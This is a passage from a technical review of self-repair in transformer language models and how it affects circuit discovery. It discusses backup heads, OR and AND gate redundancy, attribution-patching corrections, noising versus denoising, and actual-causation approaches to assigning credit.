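The evidence is still only an association. In four of the models, the overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together during training, but nobody changed one to see what happened to the other. The overshoot also depends on how it is measured. When Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the repeated name, the average score peaked at the final layer in all six models.

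Nor does weaker suppression account for most of the repair everywhere. After removing heads that contributed about 0.8 logits, they divided the response as follows:

| Model | Suppression heads | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1B | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1.4B | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
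| 6.9B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 12B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

(Positive values are logits restored, and negative values add to the loss.)

In the 410-million-parameter model, most of the repair comes from suppression heads that suppress less. In the next two models, suppression heads restore nothing, and almost all of the repair comes from other heads. The other heads might still be counterweights in the broad sense, but these results don't show whether each one responds in proportion to the damage. Overshoot explains the repair in the first model much better than in the other two.

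### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models process damaged inputs in normal use, such as text with misspelled or missing words. If self-repair helped with these inputs, training might favour it even though no ablations occur during training.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only models to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only clean sequences. They then corrupted some of the numbers, for example by replacing them. The larger model, with ten layers, stayed at least 50% accurate until about 40% of the numbers were corrupted. A model can therefore become robust to a kind of damage that was absent from its training, much as Chinchilla repairs itself despite being trained without dropout.

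They tracked the recovery by copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. In the first layer, copying at a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as copying at a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, copying at clean positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers almost all of the effect was at the final position. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on questions in ordinary language.

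This doesn't show that recovery uses the mechanisms of self-repair. Number sequences are redundant, so a model could work out the rule from the intact numbers without any component compensating for another. The researchers also disabled four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time, and the model still recovered about as well on average. That could mean later heads compensated, or that the model didn't much need the disabled ones. The researchers didn't measure how later heads responded, and they call recovery from corrupted inputs a "related but distinct" problem.

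Garg and Beck trained the larger model further on sequences with half the numbers corrupted. It could then tolerate 90% corruption instead of 40%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean sequences. If the same mechanism supports both tolerance to corruption and self-repair, the retrained model should also repair itself better when researchers ablate its heads, but Garg and Beck didn't test that.

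## What self-repair does to the search for circuits

Self-repair is a problem for researchers who look for circuits by ablating one component at a time. A head and its backup can both look unimportant, so the search leaves out components that matter (false negatives).

### Two heads, either of which is enough

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a very simple case, a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1. The next step adds the two outputs to get x and computes

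m(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The result is 1 with both heads (x = 2), 1 with either head alone (x = 1), and 0 with neither. The heads therefore act as an OR gate, so ablating one changes nothing, while ablating both destroys the behaviour.

Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of search on it. Greedy search removes one connection at a time and makes the removal permanent if the output barely changes. Removing the first head doesn't change the output, so the search discards it. Removing the second head then reduces the output to 0, so the search keeps that one. If it had started with the second head, it would have kept the first. A search that learns which connections to keep, with a penalty for each one kept, also ends up with a single head, and its starting values determine which. A gradient-based search keeps neither head, because it estimates every effect from the intact model, where x is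 2 and a small change in x doesn't affect m.

A circuit with only one of the heads is faithful but not complete.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of redundancy, overdetermination and preemption. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, the break is overdetermined, because either throw would have been enough. An OR gate works the same way. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw preempts his. Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption, and writes that single ablations would find the main cause and miss only the backup. But that is true only if the backup replaces just part of what the main cause did. If it replaces everything, ablating the main cause doesn't change the output either, so single ablations would miss both.

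### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that noising (corrupting a component in a clean run) misses the parts of an OR gate, where either part is enough, while denoising (restoring a component in a corrupted run) misses the parts of an AND gate, which needs both. Chen and colleagues add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each head contributes its own share and either method finds both heads.

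They run each search once with noising and once with denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER connections that the denoising circuit lacks, and these will be mislabelled as AND.

Chen and colleagues tested circuits that combine the two directions on three tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI. At sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, so the combined circuit contained more of what the model relies on. The difference was largest for the gradient-based search, which misses OR gates entirely. On IOI, the OR gates almost always joined heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition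 head. Heads of the same class are the ones one would expect to substitute for each other.

The combined circuits were only about as faithful as the noising-only ones, and Chen and colleagues admit this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. Their theory predicts this result, because a circuit needs only one branch of each OR gate to be faithful. Researchers who check only faithfulness would therefore not notice the improvement.

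The three gates also leave out preemption, in which a backup head writes nothing useful while the main head works. Noising the backup then removes nothing useful, and denoising it copies a useless output into the corrupted run, so a search in both directions would still miss the backup. To find it, researchers have to ablate the main head first, as Gong and colleagues do in conditional co-ablation.

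### Correcting the gradients

Patching every component separately is often too slow. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has about 2.7 billion combinations of a neuron and a position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the activation moves away from its clean value.

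Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways in which this estimate misses important components. One is saturation, where a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, so a small change in its query has little effect, even though swapping in the corrupted query might have a large one. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

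The other is cancellation, which self-repair can cause. Suppose that ablating a head removes a direct effect of 1.0 and a later layer restores 0.8, so that the true effect is 0.2. If the gradient puts the restored part at 0.99 instead of 0.8, the estimated effect is 0.01 and the head drops far down the ranking. Their correction for this, GradDrop, works as follows:

1. Choose one layer and set the gradient through its output to zero, as if that layer could not respond.
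2. Estimate every component's effect again and take the absolute value.
3. Do this for each of the model's L layers, add up the estimates and divide by L − 1.

In a ten-layer model, dropping the layer that does the repair gives an estimate of 1.0 for the head. Dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other eight gives 0.01. The total is 1.08, and dividing by nine gives 0.12. This is below the true 0.2 but twelve times the original estimate.

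AtP* combines the two corrections. On a prompt about cities and countries in Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that the basic method had missed most badly. It helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. AtP* still missed a small minority of the important components.

However, Kramár and colleagues judged AtP* by how well it predicts the effect of patching each component alone, so even a perfect version would miss both heads of an OR gate. They acknowledge that self-repair could cause false negatives that their tests don't count. They also offer a check that patches random subsets of the remaining components to bound how large a missed effect could be, but its estimates are unbiased only if components don't interact.

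Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, tried to estimate joint effects instead. They also found a source of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so it outputs 1. If a researcher removes the first position's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if both scores are removed. Any earlier component that made the head attend to the first position therefore looks unimportant.

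The gradient has the same problem. Let sₖ be the weight on position k and gₖ the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The gradient for the score of position j is

sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

which is close to zero when all the positions with much weight carry the same information. Edin and colleagues therefore recompute the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which evens out the weights. At a temperature of 2, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, so a third position with different information counts for more. They make two further changes. They hold the normalisation factor fixed, and they halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because the ordinary gradient counts that input twice.

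On a public benchmark with four models, the new method averaged 2.13 on a score for how well circuits of different sizes preserve performance, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results for every setting. The two methods did about equally well on a second score, which ignores whether a component helps or harms. For IOI in GPT-2, patching each connection exactly scored slightly higher than the new method on the first score, 2.30 against 2.24.

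Most of the gain probably comes from the two changes that don't address self-repair in attention. Edin and colleagues undid the three changes one at a time on a related problem, which was to identify the input words that matter most. Undoing the temperature change, the one that addresses self-repair, usually did the least harm. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a fact-checking dataset, one score fell from 0.62 to 0.60 without the temperature change, to 0.49 without the halving and to 0.34 without fixed normalisation.

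### How far redundancy distorts a ranking

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort short lists of numbers. Ye ranked each model's 20 heads and MLP layers in two ways, by the size of the gradient on their weights and by the accuracy lost when each was ablated alone. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting, and the correlation was negative in one of the ten sorting models. Ye calls components with large gradients and small ablation effects "gradient bloats", and those with the opposite pattern "hidden heroes".

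In the sorting models, ablating the bloats one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what one would predict from the individual results, but 14 is its ratio to the average individual loss, not to the sum of those losses. If each group had two components, as in Ye's main test, the joint loss would be about seven times the sum.

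"Bloat" is a poor name on this evidence. In the main test on sorting, ablating the bloats reduced accuracy by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the heroes, although the results varied a lot between models. The gradients seem to have been a better guide to the bloats' importance as a group than the single ablations Ye used to judge them. It is also unclear how much the components compensate for one another, because Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. Two small kinds of damage could therefore each spoil few lists alone but many together, even without any compensation.

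Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured interactions in a real circuit. They run the rest of the model on either the clean or the corrupted prompt, and give one component its activation from either prompt. If Y is the output, with the rest of the model listed first and the component second, then

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

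denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

For one head in a gate with two heads and a maximum output of 1 (or 2 for the ADDER gate), these come to:

| Gate | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts, using corrupted prompts that contain three unrelated names. Name mover 9.9 had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.58 logits, but its noising effect was only 0.29 logits, the twelfth largest. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

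Denoising missed different heads. Noising ranked all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, but denoising ranked only one of them there, because each can help only if other heads are working too.

A head's interaction score combines its interactions with everything else in the model, so it can't show which heads replace which. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that a head is a backup for the name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the noising effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 barely changed. The effect of head 10.2, whose interaction with the rest of the model was close to zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

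Large groups of heads can also make the damage from ablation worse. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it is ablated.

The size of these interactions depends on the prompts. The noising and denoising rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names, but 0.51 when they used three new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with new names was 0.15. Interactions were negligible in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs to test circuit-finding methods, so success on such models is little evidence that a method can handle redundancy.

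### Do the important components still show up?

Self-repair arguably does little to hinder the search for circuits. Repair is usually partial, and a few components account for most of the performance on many tasks, so most of the important ones should still have visible effects when ablated. Mueller accepts part of this argument, noting that components with the same effect often add to one another, in which case single ablations can find each of them.

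Suppose a search keeps every component whose ablation causes a measured drop of at least 0.1 logits, and the model restores 70% of what each ablation removes. Ablating a head that contributes 2 logits still causes a drop of 0.6, so the search keeps it. Ablating a head that contributes 0.25 causes a drop of only 0.075, so the search misses it. Repair would not change the ranking of components if the share restored were the same for all of them. But Rushing and Nanda found different amounts of repair for heads in the same layer, so a head with a large contribution and a lot of repair can rank below a head with a small contribution and no repair.

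IOI in GPT-2 small is a hard case for the argument. A researcher who ranked heads by noising would find head 9.9 in the top 26 but not in the top ten. Even removing all three name movers together has little effect on the logit difference. In Pythia-410M, the repair slightly exceeded the loss, so an ablation would make the removed heads look harmful. Larger Pythia models repaired much less on the same task, so the argument is probably safer for them.

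Narrow tasks make the problem worse because the same components can replace one another on every prompt. Mueller gives the example of two neurons that both raise the scores of country names, one in response to geographical terms and the other to political terms. On a narrow set of questions, either neuron might be enough. More varied questions would include some where only one neuron responds, and ablating it could then reveal its effect.

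Mueller also disagrees that missing a few components is acceptable. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, searches will keep missing the more redundant kinds, and the resulting account of the model will be biased as well as incomplete.

### Which head deserves the credit?

Suppose a main head writes "Mary" and a backup head would have written it if the main head were absent. Ablating the main head doesn't change the answer, so a simple "would it have happened anyway?" test implies that the main head was not the cause. Theories of actual causation, which concern what caused a particular outcome, are meant to avoid this conclusion.

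*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit scores only of men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If Alice had been a man, the bank would have checked the credit score and still refused. But if we hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check, changing Alice's gender changes the outcome. The cause of the rejection was therefore gender, not credit.

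The same reasoning works for heads. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses a definition from Halpern and Pearl. Roughly, a set of variables is an actual cause if changing it while holding some others at their actual values would prevent the outcome, and no smaller set would do. If a researcher holds the backup at its idle output and ablates the main head, the model no longer outputs "Mary", so the main head was a cause. Ablating the idle backup while the main head works changes nothing, so the backup was not a cause. Researchers do something very similar when they freeze later components to measure a direct effect.

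In the OR gate, both heads are active. If one keeps its actual output, ablating the other doesn't prevent the outcome, so the heads are a cause only as a pair. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a rule by Chockler and Halpern for dividing the credit. It gives a component 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other components one has to change before the outcome depends on that component. Each head in the OR gate gets a half, and each of three interchangeable heads would get a third. The rule would also give the idle backup a half if applied mechanically, because the outcome depends on the backup once the main head is gone. One therefore has to decide whether a component was a cause before applying the rule.

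The backups in GPT-2 small are partly active in the intact model, so some of the answer should be attributed to them. An explanation of why the model answered "Mary" can leave out the extra amount they would contribute if the main heads were removed, but a researcher who wants to remove the ability has to account for it. Edin and colleagues similarly hold that gradients should estimate a joint effect only if the change in question would affect all the interacting parts.

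An exact search for actual causes quickly becomes impractical because each extra component doubles the number of sets that could be held fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues sample these sets instead. They test the method on models that include synthetic ones and a deployed valuation model, but not on attention heads. Sampling can also miss a dependency that appears only when one of a few sets is held fixed.

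### Choosing an ablation

For whole heads and layers, the sources favour replacing an output with a realistic one over setting it to zero. Mueller considers zero ablation unprincipled unless zero is the component's normal resting value. Zero ablation also tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream. Results also depend on the replacement prompt. When the corrupted prompts swap the two names, noising ranks none of the IOI circuit's four induction heads in the top 26. When they use three new names, it ranks one of those heads, 5.5, second. Replacement prompts similar to the original keep interactions small, while dissimilar ones expose more of the circuit, so both are worth trying. Researchers should also check how much of the signal they have removed, since Ahmad and colleagues showed that the same kind of ablation can remove different amounts on different prompts.

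Running both noising and denoising can detect interactions with fairly little compute. A large gap between a head's two effects suggests that its rank depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

Fixing the normalisation factor makes sense for measuring what a component itself contributes. It usually helped in tests by Edin and colleagues, but for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of their two scores was better without it on five of six datasets. If the goal is to predict how the model will behave without the component, the factor should be free to change, as it would in practice.

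The most direct check for redundancy is to ablate components together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more groups of three or more, so researchers can't test every combination. They can group heads that seem to do the same job, then compare the performance lost when the whole group is ablated with the sum of the losses from ablating each head alone. They can also ablate the heads they have already found and search again. For very large models, Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components with gradients and then patching the top candidates one by one. The patching removes false positives but won't recover redundant components that the ranking missed.

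A joint loss greater than the sum of the individual losses suggests that components can replace one another, while a smaller one suggests that they depend on one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a smaller joint loss in all 36 pairs that combined an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. An all-or-nothing measure of accuracy, like the one Ye used, could show a greater joint loss even if no component replaces another, so the logit difference is safer for this comparison.
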